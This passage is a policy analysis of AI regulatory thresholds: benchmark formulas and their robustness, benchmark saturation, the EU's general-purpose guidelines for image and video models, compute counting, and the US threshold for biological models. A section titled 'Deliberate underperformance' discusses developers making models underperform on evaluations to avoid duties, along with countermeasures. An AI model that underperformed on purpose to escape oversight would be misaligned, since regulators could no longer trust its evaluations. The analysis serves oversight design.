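Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking changes when the data change. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Thirty-three models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means that 23 pairs have switched order.

First they added random errors to the benchmark scores. Errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.966, and 5 points gave 0.913. For 10 points they report two values, 0.7208 and 0.8182. The higher one is probably correct, because no whole number of pairs would produce the lower one.

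Leaving out any one benchmark gave tau values between 0.913 and 0.932. With only two benchmarks left, tau ranged from 0.799 to 0.883. Removing models at random and recalculating the weights had little effect. Even with 30 of the 33 models removed, tau averaged 0.813.

They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they also call the analysis preliminary. This seems right for the ranking as a whole, but a regulator needs to know which side of the threshold a model is on, and the study doesn't report how many models crossed it. Mistral Large, at 0.94, is only 0.05 below GPT-4o, a gap that four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond would close. Under the formula, the smallest random errors they tested shift a model's score by about 0.13 (one standard deviation). If the threshold stayed fixed, errors of that size would lift Mistral Large over it roughly one time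 in three.

Differences between evaluators can be larger still. Hobbhahn and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, while Vals AI lists two versions of it at 50.3% and 53.8%. Using even the 50.3% figure would raise GPT-4o's combined score by about 0.2. This supports the authors' demand for an exact test procedure. They specify that the model reasons step by step on the question-and-answer tests, without seeing worked examples, and that the developer averages three runs on each of these tests except MMLU-Pro. They suggest that the regulator could also supply the code.

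### Deliberate underperformance

A developer that wants to avoid the extra duties could train its model to do worse on the relevant tests, or run the tests in a way that doesn't show the model's full abilities. The second method is easier with agents, because their results depend heavily on the tools and instructions the developer provides.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or to lower the score, and would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to find violations. If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the developer claims to have used, the regulator's result would count. They also expect concern for reputation to discourage developers from deliberately scoring low, since customers would take a low score as a sign of a poor model.

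The reputation argument works best while developers advertise their results on the same tests, because a poor result does little harm to a developer's reputation once nobody publishes scores on that test. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting its scores on that benchmark.

The staged procedure also makes cheating easier than it would be under the formula alone. OpenAI's o3-mini has the highest score in the example table, 3.11. If its developer had deliberately lowered its GPQA-diamond result from 66% to 39%, the formula would still give 2.22, more than twice the threshold. But the stricter reading of the procedure would exclude the model before anyone calculated a score. A regulator could reduce this risk by running the full set of tests on a few models that were excluded early.

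### The basket in 2026

Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that are widely accepted, general, public and affordable, with an upper limit of roughly $1,000 or three days of one person's work. They also rule out saturated benchmarks, which they define as those where the three most capable general-purpose models score within one percentage point of the ceiling, normally 100%.

By this rule, GPQA-diamond was not saturated in October 2026. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a page that collects results from several evaluators, lists scores of 96.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 95.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 95.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. All three scores come from tests by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Vals AI had similar figures in September, but it had already stopped testing new models on the benchmark, which it considered saturated.

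The regulator could reach the same conclusion as Vals AI by lowering the ceiling, which the rule permits if some questions are faulty. According to LabIndex, a site that summarises benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. That would put the ceiling at 92%, which the leading models already exceed. A model can score above the ceiling because it can still give the official answer to a faulty question, by luck or because it has seen the question before. Whether GPQA-diamond is saturated therefore depends on how many questions the regulator believes are faulty.

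The EvalEval Coalition (2026), whose work includes Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues' *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), instead uses a statistical definition, under which a benchmark is saturated when nobody can reliably tell the top models apart and their scores approach the ceiling that models reach in practice. By this definition, it found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. GPQA-diamond would probably qualify, because the three leaders in Epoch AI's tests are within 0.8 points of one another, while the standard error of a single result is about 1.5 points. This definition suits a threshold better than the one-point rule, because a test that can't separate the leading models can't be used to draw a line between them, even if they all still have five points to gain.

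The results are similar for MMLU-Pro. AnotherWrapper's *MMLU-Pro*, another page of collected scores, lists the leader, Claude Fable 5.1, at 92.4% in October 2026. That is well outside the one-point margin, yet Stanford AIMS Lab lists the benchmark as saturated. The closest recent figures for the competition problems come from Vals AI's *MATH 500*, which uses a smaller selection from the same collection. The top three models scored between 96.0% and 96.4% in January 2026, and Vals AI has retired that test as well. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves thought HumanEval might have been saturated by May 2025.

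The one-point rule keeps GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro in the basket, and would probably keep the mathematics problems too, although evaluators now favour other benchmarks. The formula would then barely distinguish between high-scoring models. A model with 95% on all four benchmarks scores 4.39 and one with 97% scores 4.60, a smaller gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in the original table.

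SWE-bench Verified has other problems that no saturation rule would detect. It contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, a model is given a description of a fault and edits the code to fix it, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks.

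The company audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the repair, and others checked for features that were not in the task description. If all 82 tasks were impossible, a model could score at most about 84% without cheating.

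OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task for at least some of the problems. The projects are public and many developers train on public code, so this needn't be cheating, but it does mean that part of a score reflects memory.

The automatic tests also wrongly pass some repairs. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the original projects reviewed repairs that had passed and would have rejected many of them. The sample covered only three of the twelve projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

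Hobbhahn and colleagues require public test questions so that developers can assess their own models, but public questions are the most likely to end up in training data. They suggest that the regulator could keep additional hidden tests. This would help, but developers could then no longer be sure of their results in advance, and one of the main attractions of the formula is that developers can calculate their own status.

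### A combined score that already exists

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows how a combined score can remain usable when its benchmarks change. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as a single scale of general capability that allows comparisons even after individual tests have become saturated. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and some of its researchers co-wrote. But Epoch AI runs the index independently.

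Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the calculation, which borrows from the statistics of school examinations. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected result is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores improve around that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, two benchmarks in the index, are equally difficult, but a model must gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Steep benchmarks separate similar models well and saturate sooner.

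Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the available results. Models don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap to link them. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Old tests stay in and help to place older models, while new ones extend the scale upwards. Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula requires a result on every benchmark in the basket, and replacing a benchmark changes what a score of 0.99 means.

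The index also has a stricter safeguard against uninformative tests. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's results are between 10% and 90% after a correction for guessing. A result of 95% on GPQA-diamond is corrected to about 93%, so it wouldn't count towards the four.

The drawback for legal purposes is that a model's value can change when Epoch AI adds data, even if the model has no new results, so an unchanged model could cross the threshold. Epoch AI fixes two points on the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If a regulator chose GPT-5 as its reference model, the threshold would stay at 150 for as long as Epoch AI kept these anchors, but other models could still move relative to it. Epoch AI also publishes a 90% range for each value, and a law would have to specify what happens when that range includes the threshold.

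A single scale also hides differences between leading models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score and led in mathematics, but not in software engineering. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns in its FAQ that highly specialised models may score low on the general index even if they are very capable in their own field.

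### Can a moving test give legal certainty?

Developers want to know in advance which rules apply to them. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that benchmarks alone don't yet provide this certainty, because they become saturated, new ones keep replacing them and there is no standard way to run them. The submission comments on the Commission's draft guidelines, not on the formula. It also calls capability tests the best measure in principle and asks for them as an optional alternative to the compute threshold.

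Hobbhahn and colleagues propose making the changes predictable. The regulator would review the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months, with help from an expert group. It would remove saturated tests and reset the threshold to separate the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest of the rest. Between reviews, a developer could put its results into the published formula and compare its model's score with the threshold. Older models would lose their status as the threshold rose.

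This deals well with the lack of a standard procedure and gives reasonable certainty about finished models. It is much less useful to a developer planning a training run, who can't measure the model's score in advance and doesn't know whether the regulator will have changed the tests, weights and threshold by the time the model is ready. Compute would therefore still have to be the first filter. The review also relies on someone having already judged which models are the most advanced. The formula can only apply that judgement consistently to new models.

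### What the method needs from a modality

The calculation does not depend on language, but Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that the result is only as general as the models and benchmarks behind it, and that coding tests would not help assess biological capabilities. Another modality would need its own table, and it must meet several conditions to have one.

This approach needs many models that can be run on the same tests. The ranking held up in the experiment that removed 30 models because results on the four tests rise and fall together, so almost any sensible weights give a similar order. Researchers would still need a large and varied set of models to find out whether test results in a new field also rise and fall together.

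The formula also requires several tests that specialists accept and that measure different skills. With only one test, the analysis just returns that test's score. If the tests are all versions of the same one, the first component will look impressive but measure only a narrow skill.

Finally, one factor has to explain most of the variation. If skill at one task in a field did not predict skill at another, the first component would explain little more than any single test does, and small changes in the data could alter the weights completely. In that case, a regulator would do better to set a separate threshold for each task. How well biological models meet these conditions depends on the tests their developers use.

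Even a modality that meets all of them gets its own scale. Zero is the average of the models in the table, so a score of 0.99 for image generators would not be comparable to 0.99 for chatbots. Epoch AI's approach could link two scales if enough models had scores on both sets of tests, which is possible for chatbots that also generate images. A model that handles only protein sequences can't be scored on a language test, so linking the protein and language scales would require chatbots with scores on the protein tests.

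## Image, video and multimodal generators under the Commission's guidelines

The EU's extra duties can apply to an image or video generator only if it counts as general-purpose. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

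This figure is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk, and its duties are lighter. According to the European Commission's FAQ, they include keeping technical documentation, informing companies that build on the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. These two duties may matter most for image generators because they learn from pictures that other people made.

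### How the Commission arrived at 10^23

Under recital 98 of the Act, a model with at least a billion parameters that was trained on "a large amount of data" should count as general-purpose. The recital doesn't define "large", so the Commission looked at how much compute developers typically use to train models of about that size.

The European Commission first proposed 10^22 operations, in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft for public comment. It later raised the figure to 10^23 because it had removed some models from the draft's reference list, not because of new evidence about what models can do. A footnote explains that the removed models took less than 10^23 operations to train, but that academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, so the Commission considered them unrepresentative of the models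 the Act should cover.

The eight models on the final list have 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and were trained with 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Seven are language models, one is an image generator and none generates video. The threshold for video is therefore based entirely on other kinds of model.

The evidence is thin even for images. Only one image generator helps to justify the threshold, and its estimated compute is 1.08 × 10^23 operations before rounding, which is barely above it. The Commission assumed that the model's chips ran at 50% of their peak speed. If they ran at 46% or less, the model would be below the threshold.

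The draft also applied its threshold more strictly. The AI Office presumed that a text or image model was general-purpose above 10^22 and not below it, unless there was evidence to the contrary. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, describes the final figure as an indicative threshold. The Commission allows exceptions both above and below it, and may consider benchmarks in future. In the draft, the AI Office had called benchmarks "too immature" to be a reliable basis for deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

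The July document is formally the annex to a communication that approves the content of draft guidelines. The European Commission provides the text in all 24 official EU languages on a publication page with almost the same title, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

### Why images and video count and music does not

The European Commission includes language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because, in the Commission's view, no other modality gives them such a wide range of capabilities. It concedes that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of visual output, which makes them useful for many different tasks.

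The same argument seems to apply to music. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 operations to generate songs from text prompts. The model meets the indicative test, because singing lyrics counts as generating speech, but the Commission would exclude it if it can only make music. Yet writing film scores, advertising jingles and lullabies arguably involves tasks as distinct as drawing portraits, logos and floor plans. The Commission relies on Recital 99 for images and video, but that recital also lists audio among the typical outputs of general-purpose models. The Commission gives no reason for treating music differently.

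If music generators are not general-purpose, the Commission can leave music out of any future set of high-impact thresholds by modality, however good the best generator becomes.

The Commission also excludes models that can only sharpen low-resolution pictures or fill in damaged parts of them, even if they were trained with 10^24 operations. It treats these models as meeting the indicative test because they "can generate images", although the test requires them to turn text into images. The wording is probably left over from the draft test, which covered any model that generates images. The exclusion is sensible under either test, but the inconsistency leaves some doubt about whether image editors that work from a picture and a written instruction together meet the current one.

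### How far image and video generators are from 10^25

The image generator in the Commission's guidelines used about a hundredth of the compute that triggers the presumption of high-impact capabilities. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which comes to at least 3.6 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula, over 300 times as many as the image generator. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the two fields, because the image generator has only a billion parameters and was not meant to represent leading models. Companies that sell leading generators mostly keep their training compute secret.

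It is technically possible to train a video generator with more than 10^25 operations. In an example involving a language model, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. On these assumptions, 10^25 operations take 5.6 million chip-hours, or about 23 days on 10,000 chips. A large company could do this if it expected enough customers.

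Video compute is harder to estimate than text compute. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out the work a transformer does to compare each token with the others in the same input, because this work is a small part of the total when inputs are short. For that to hold, the number of tokens in the input must be well below 12 times the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model.

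A video clip can have tens of thousands of tokens. If a clip has 72,000 tokens and the video model has a width of 6,000, the width is a twelfth of the token count. Comparing every token with every other then takes at least as much compute as everything the formula counts. The developer could therefore calculate 6 × 10^24 operations for a training run that actually took 1.2 × 10^25.

The final guidelines reduce this danger by recommending the formula only for some large language models, whereas the draft allowed it for all large transformers. But in both versions, the condition for using the formula seems to contain a mistake. It compares a twelfth of the number of input tokens with the model's number of parameters instead of its width. Practically every model meets this condition, since a billion parameters would be enough for an input of almost 12 billion tokens. A video developer would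 therefore do better to calculate compute from chip-hours.

A developer whose video generator exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished, and strongly advises developers to add other details, including the model's input and output modalities. It will also consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a generator at 1.1 × 10^25 has a better case than one at 5 × 10^25. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

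The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to keep a model out of the systemic-risk category. A filter that blocks sexual images of real people, for example, can later count as one of the measures that the developer has to take against systemic risk, but it can't change the model's classification. This makes sense, because users can sometimes get around a filter and a developer can remove one. The developer's best argument is therefore that its model can't do what leading chatbots can. This argument has some support, because the Commission writes of the "most advanced models" in general, without dividing them by modality.

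### Measuring the best image and video generators

Suppose a regulator wanted a separate high-impact line for image generators, based on performance. The best-known way to compare these models is a preference ranking. People enter a prompt on a website, see two pictures from unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. The website turns the votes into ratings, usually with a formula that also underlies chess ratings:

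probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

If model A's rating is 100 points higher than model B's, people should prefer A's picture about 64% of the time. With a 15-point lead, they should prefer it only 52% of the time, and a result of that size would exceed two standard errors only after roughly 2,100 direct comparisons.

The predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings. If the website added 500 points to every model, the predictions would stay the same, so a rating of 1,200 means nothing by itself. If every generator went from making obviously fake pictures to making pictures that fool most people, but the order and the gaps stayed the same, the ratings would not change. A preference ranking can therefore show which generator people like best and by how much, but not when a generator becomes capable of something new.

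A regulator could still choose a cut-off, such as the top five models or every model within 50 points of the leader, which would mean winning at least 43% of comparisons with it. But it would have no better reason to choose five models than eight, or 50 points than 80.

Hobbhahn and colleagues' idea of a reference model would help a little. The regulator could keep one generator available for testing and count a new model as high-impact if people prefer its pictures to the reference generator's at least half the time. This would be a fair way to apply "match or exceed", and it would not depend on which other models are on a website. However, the votes would still reflect taste. People may prefer a portrait with dramatic lighting to a dull snapshot, even though the snapshot would make a more convincing fake.

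Prompt-following tests are less subjective. GenEval, a widely used test for images, prompts the generator for particular objects in particular numbers, colours and positions, and software checks whether the picture contains them. The result is the percentage of prompts followed correctly, so a given score has a fixed meaning, unlike a preference rating. A generator that scores 90% is reliable enough for many uses. But the test does not measure realism, since a cartoon of three red apples passes as easily as a photograph of them. It also becomes saturated, as the language tests do.

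Video needs more measurements, because a clip can have faults from one frame to the next even if every frame looks good. VBench, a suite of automatic tests, divides video quality into 16 dimensions, such as whether a person's appearance stays the same, how smooth the motion is and how much movement there is. Some of these dimensions conflict. For example, a clip in which almost nothing moves will be very smooth and consistent but will score low on movement.

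Conflicts of this kind are a problem for any formula like the one for language models. If generators that produce more movement tend to be less consistent, the first principal component may partly describe a style of video, from still to lively, in which case a high score would not mean a better generator. Researchers would have to check for this with real scores before anyone used a combined video score in law.

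For deceptive images, a different test would have a natural cut-off. Researchers could show people a photograph next to a generated picture and ask which one is generated. If people are right only half the time, they are guessing, and the pictures can't become any more convincing to them. A threshold near 50% would be absolute, so it couldn't identify the most advanced generators. Once ten models had reached 50%, all ten would meet the threshold and the test couldn't distinguish between them.

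### Realism, access and number of users

Someone faking a photograph of a politician accepting a bribe needs a model that makes realistic pictures, whether or not it can also write software or solve physics problems. Someone making sexual images of a real person needs a good likeness and a model that doesn't refuse. For this, a free two-year-old generator running on a home computer without a filter could be more useful than the best current model with a company's safeguards.

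Small modifications make the problem worse. According to the European Commission, anyone who modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, this is about 67,000 chip-hours on the same kind of chip. Teaching a generator to draw a particular person takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission set the limit high to spare developers who adapt existing models, which is reasonable for most of them, but it means that compute rules will almost never apply to people who adapt a model for abuse. The new EU ban on systems that generate such images addresses this more directly.

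If harm depends on how many people use a model, a regulator could count users. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another of the external studies for the Joint Research Centre. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model through an app, a website or an API, which lets other software use the model.

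They are mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation may shift a few users' opinions slightly, which hardly matters if it has a thousand users but could affect public debate if it has a hundred million. Their other examples are gender stereotypes in creative writing, a bias towards American cultural norms and false information about climate change. Models below the frontier can cause these problems too, even when their users have no bad intentions.

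Röttger and colleagues think the harm from these risks is probably less severe than the harm from the most capable models, because reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But experts disagree about whether the most capable models will cause catastrophes, while harm from biased models with many users is "almost certainly" happening already.

Under the proposal, developers would send the AI Office monthly user numbers. According to CADE's summary of the study, *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, developers with only a few thousand users would not have to report, while a model that reaches millions could face additional oversight. Most companies already collect these figures, so reporting them would add little work.

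The definition suits chatbots better than image generators. The person who reads a chatbot's answer is usually the person who asked for it, but a fake video can be seen by far more people than use the generator. Suppose 3,000 people use a video generator and one of them makes a clip that ten million people watch. The model's reach is still 3,000, and its developer would probably not have to report. Someone who appears in an abusive image may also never have used the generator. To apply the idea to images and video, a regulator would need to estimate how many people see the output, which developers generally can't measure once a file has left their website.

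Reach would also be a poor substitute for capability. A free generator that makes average pictures can have more users than an excellent paid one, so user numbers partly reflect price and marketing. A very capable model available to only fifty selected customers has almost no reach, but it could still be dangerous if someone stole it. Reach can also be measured only after release, which is too late for precautions during training. Nobody has a reliable count of users for models that people download and run themselves.

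Some of the extra duties would do little to reduce risks that come from a model's popularity. For example, protecting a model from theft does not reduce the stereotypes in its pictures. Röttger and colleagues also ask whether the duties that follow from classification would reduce the risks they describe.

Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but Article 3(65), which is binding, defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities. A designation based on user numbers alone would therefore be open to challenge, even though reach is among the criteria in Annex XIII. Röttger and colleagues propose reach as one criterion among several, which avoids most of these objections. For an image generator, the Commission could combine reach with a test of how realistic the images are. A generator that produces convincing photographs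 for fifty million people would be a much stronger candidate for designation than one that meets only one of these criteria.

Another study in the series, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, would add tests of harmful behaviour to tests of capability. For image generators, such a test could record how often a model produces a sexual image of a named person on request. This would be closer to the actual harm than any measure of quality. But it would fit awkwardly with the Commission's position on safeguards, because a generator might do well only thanks to its filter. The test could therefore provide a reason to designate a model, but not to exempt one.

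### Counting compute in a multimodal model

Many leading models handle several modalities at once, so a developer has to know which operations to add together. The European Commission uses two totals, neither of which distinguishes between modalities. It counts only compute that directly changes the model's parameters for the 10^23 test, but all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions, for the 10^25 threshold.

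A developer might use 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model on text and 4 × 10^24 to train it on images. Neither part reaches the threshold of 10^25, but together they total 1.2 × 10^25. Whether the model is above the threshold depends on how the developer builds it.

If the developer trains one model on both kinds of data, all the operations count and the model is above the threshold. The result is the same if it trains two models and merges their parameters, or if it starts the image training from the finished language model, because the Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing parameters that go into a new model. Many image generators use part of a language model to interpret the prompt. If the developer builds in the language model for that purpose, the language model's 8 × 10^24 operations appear to count toward the image generator's total, even though the image generator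 can't generate text. The guidelines don't specify whether the whole amount counts when a developer copies only some of the parameters.

The total is much lower if the developer only uses the language model to write captions for the training pictures. The Commission then counts the operations for writing the captions, including captions that the developer discards, but not the training of the model that wrote them. For a billion captions, with 500 tokens processed for each by a model with 100 billion parameters, this comes to:

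10^9 × 500 × 2 × 10^11 = 10^23 operations

The factor is two instead of six because the language model is not trained on these tokens. The image generator's total rises from 4 × 10^24 to 4.1 × 10^24 and stays well below the threshold. If the developer publishes the captions, it doesn't have to count the compute used to generate them.

The developer could also keep the two models separate and let the chatbot send requests to the image generator. The Act distinguishes a model from a system built from models, so the two totals would probably remain separate. A customer who asks for a picture might not notice any difference from the combined model.

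Uncertainty in the estimates also matters when a total is this close to the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true total, so a developer whose true total was 1.2 × 10^25 could honestly estimate 9.3 × 10^24 and have no reason to notify the Commission yet.

A regulator could give each modality its own threshold instead of adding everything together. The extra duties could then apply only to the modality that exceeds its threshold, which for the example might mean evaluating the model's pictures but not its text. Or they could apply to the whole model as soon as any modality exceeds its threshold. If the threshold is 10^25 for every modality, the example model stays below it under both rules. The results change if images have a lower threshold. The table assumes 10^25 for text and 2 × 10^24 for images, a figure chosen only for illustration.

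| Training compute | All compute together, line at 10^25 | Each modality separately | One modality is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 text, 4 × 10^24 images | Above | Duties for images only | Duties for the whole model |
| 9 × 10^24 text, 1.5 × 10^24 images | Above | No extra duties | No extra duties |
| 3 × 10^24 text, 4 × 10^24 images | Below | Duties for images only | Duties for the whole model |

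The case for a single total is mostly practical, because it avoids having to decide which operations belong to which modality, which can be arbitrary. When a model learns from a picture of 256 tokens with a caption of 50 tokens, both change the same parameters. By token count, the picture accounts for 84% of the compute, but the model may have learned as much about language as about drawing. A single total also allows for the possibility that training on one modality improves another.

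A single total puts the model in the second row above the threshold, even though it is unremarkable in both modalities. It would also miss the model in the third row, which might be one of the best image generators in the world.

Separate duties for each modality would be the most precise rule, but they fit the Act badly because Article 51 classifies whole models. They would also be hard to apply, because a provider can't protect only a model's image generation from theft when the same parameters also handle other modalities.

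Letting one modality qualify a model fits the Act better and would catch the model in the third row. It works best with performance tests, because a regulator can test images and text separately even when it can't separate the compute behind them. The Commission could keep the single compute total as a first filter, then use image tests to find strong generators below it. The drawback is that a company that added an excellent image generator to a modest chatbot would take on extra duties for the whole model. It could avoid those duties by keeping the two as separate models behind the same chat window, so the rule would need to cover models that a company offers together as one product.

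## The US threshold for models trained on biological sequences

The United States has already tried a separate compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences, in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order lasted less than fifteen months, but in that time problems emerged with both the number it set and the wording of the threshold.

### What developers had to report

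Section 4.2(b), printed in the Federal Register (2023), imposed reporting duties for any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the duties began above 10^23 operations. The Secretary of Commerce had to define new technical conditions and keep them up to date, and both thresholds applied until the new conditions were defined.

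A company developing a model above the relevant threshold had to tell the federal government about its current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how it protected the runs and the weights from attackers. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour. Until official guidance on these tests came out, the company had to include any results on whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop or obtain biological weapons. Companies that only intended to develop such a model had the same duties, so the government could learn of a training run before it started.

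These duties were fairly light. A company didn't need permission to train or release a model, and if it had run no tests for biological misuse before the guidance appeared, it had no results to report.

It is not entirely clear whether the duties covered smaller biological models. They applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters and being useful in a wide range of contexts. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 3 trillion nucleotides takes about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, which is above the biological threshold, but such a model has too few parameters to meet the definition. Section 4.2(b) refers to "any model", which suggests that compute alone determined coverage for the time being, though a developer could have argued that a model also had to meet the definition.

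The order gives no reason for choosing 10^23. The White House set the number before it had the results of two studies that the order commissioned in section 4.4(a). One was a report on which types of AI model might present chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and the other was a National Academies study that would cover models trained on biological data.

Officials may have placed both thresholds just above the largest training runs they knew of. Heim and Koessler think the general threshold probably covered no existing model in mid-2024, and the leading American protein models of 2023 were somewhat below 10^23. The thousandfold gap between the thresholds is harder to explain. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, which would put the lower threshold at 10^24. Officials may have lowered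 it by another factor of ten because they were more cautious about biology, but this is a guess.

### The models above the threshold

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, published in January 2024, gives the best picture of the field at the time. It covers nearly a hundred models and 30 datasets. Epoch AI searched published surveys, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads, so it would have missed models that companies kept secret.

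Over a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. The study highlights one that exceeded it, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. It has 100 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens, most of which stand for single amino acids. The usual formula gives:

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 operations

A calculation from the hardware is less exact. The developers used 768 Nvidia A100 chips between 18 January and 30 June 2023. At full speed, these chips could have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, so a total of 6 × 10^23 means they averaged 18% of peak speed. That is low but believable for a long run with interruptions. At the 50% that the European Commission assumes in its examples, the total would have been 1.7 × 10^24. Both totals are well above the threshold, even though the training run was only about the size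 of the one for GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released three years earlier.

The order probably didn't apply to xTrimoPGLM-100B, because its developers are Chinese. The reporting duties were based on the Defense Production Act, a law about American industry, and the Commerce Department later proposed to limit them to people and organisations from or in the United States. In early 2024, the lower threshold may not have covered any publicly known American model.

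That was unlikely to last. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train biological models had grown 8 to 10 times a year over the previous six years. At that rate, a developer who used 10^22 operations one year would reach 10^23 about a year later. The growth figure describes larger models, because Epoch AI left out the smallest 20%, 30% or 40% of training runs in each 12-month period before fitting a trend. It acknowledges there is no principled way to choose the cut-off, but all three gave similar growth rates, from 8.7 to 10.4 times a year.

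At least two prominent American models have crossed the threshold since. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 1.1 × 10^24 operations to train. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, which comes to 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is 22 times the biological threshold but less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

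These figures suggest that growth in the compute used to train the largest models slowed after 2023. Evo 2 used 3.7 times as much compute as the lower estimate for xTrimoPGLM-100B, whose preprint appeared about 19 months earlier. If compute had grown eightfold a year, Evo 2 would have used about 27 times as much. The comparison covers only two models and leaves out unpublished ones, so it is weak evidence about the field. But it does show why a regulator shouldn't set a threshold for several years ahead by extending a trend from a young field.

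### The gap in "primarily"

A developer could train a model on an enormous amount of biological data without training it primarily on such data. Epoch AI pointed this out by comparing all known protein sequences with the training data of a large language model.

The researchers estimated that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences, after making rough allowance for entries that appear in several databases. They assumed an average length of 200 amino acids and one token per amino acid:

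7 × 10^9 × 200 = 1.4 × 10^12 tokens

All known protein sequences together amount to 1.4 trillion tokens. A language model trained with 10^25 operations typically learns from about 10 trillion tokens. If its developer included every known protein sequence in that total, proteins would make up 14% of the data. The model would not be "primarily" biological, so only the general threshold of 10^26 operations would apply, and its training would have used a tenth of that.

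The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed protein length. With an average of 300 amino acids, the share would be 21%, and proteins would need to average over 714 amino acids to make up more than half the data. Many language models are now trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. With 36 trillion, as in one of the European Commission's examples, the share at the original length would fall to 4%.

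If each token takes the same amount of compute, the developer of the 10-trillion-token model would spend 1.4 × 10^24 operations on proteins. That is fourteen times the biological threshold and more than twice the formula's estimate for xTrimoPGLM-100B. The mixed model would also have to learn English, programming and everything else with the same parameters, so it might still be worse at biology. But Epoch AI's researchers thought such models could match or outperform smaller models trained only on biology, and users could give the mixed models instructions in plain language.

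Galactica-120B is an example of a mixed model. Meta released it in 2022 as a language model for science, trained mostly on text but also on biological databases, including UniProt for proteins and RefSeq for genetic sequences. It has 120 billion parameters and processed about 450 billion tokens in training, which comes to 3.2 × 10^23 operations. That is above the biological threshold, but the threshold probably didn't apply because sequences were a minority of the data. Galactica shows that developers had good scientific reasons to build mixed models well before anyone had a legal reason to, though it is not evidence that such models are dangerous.

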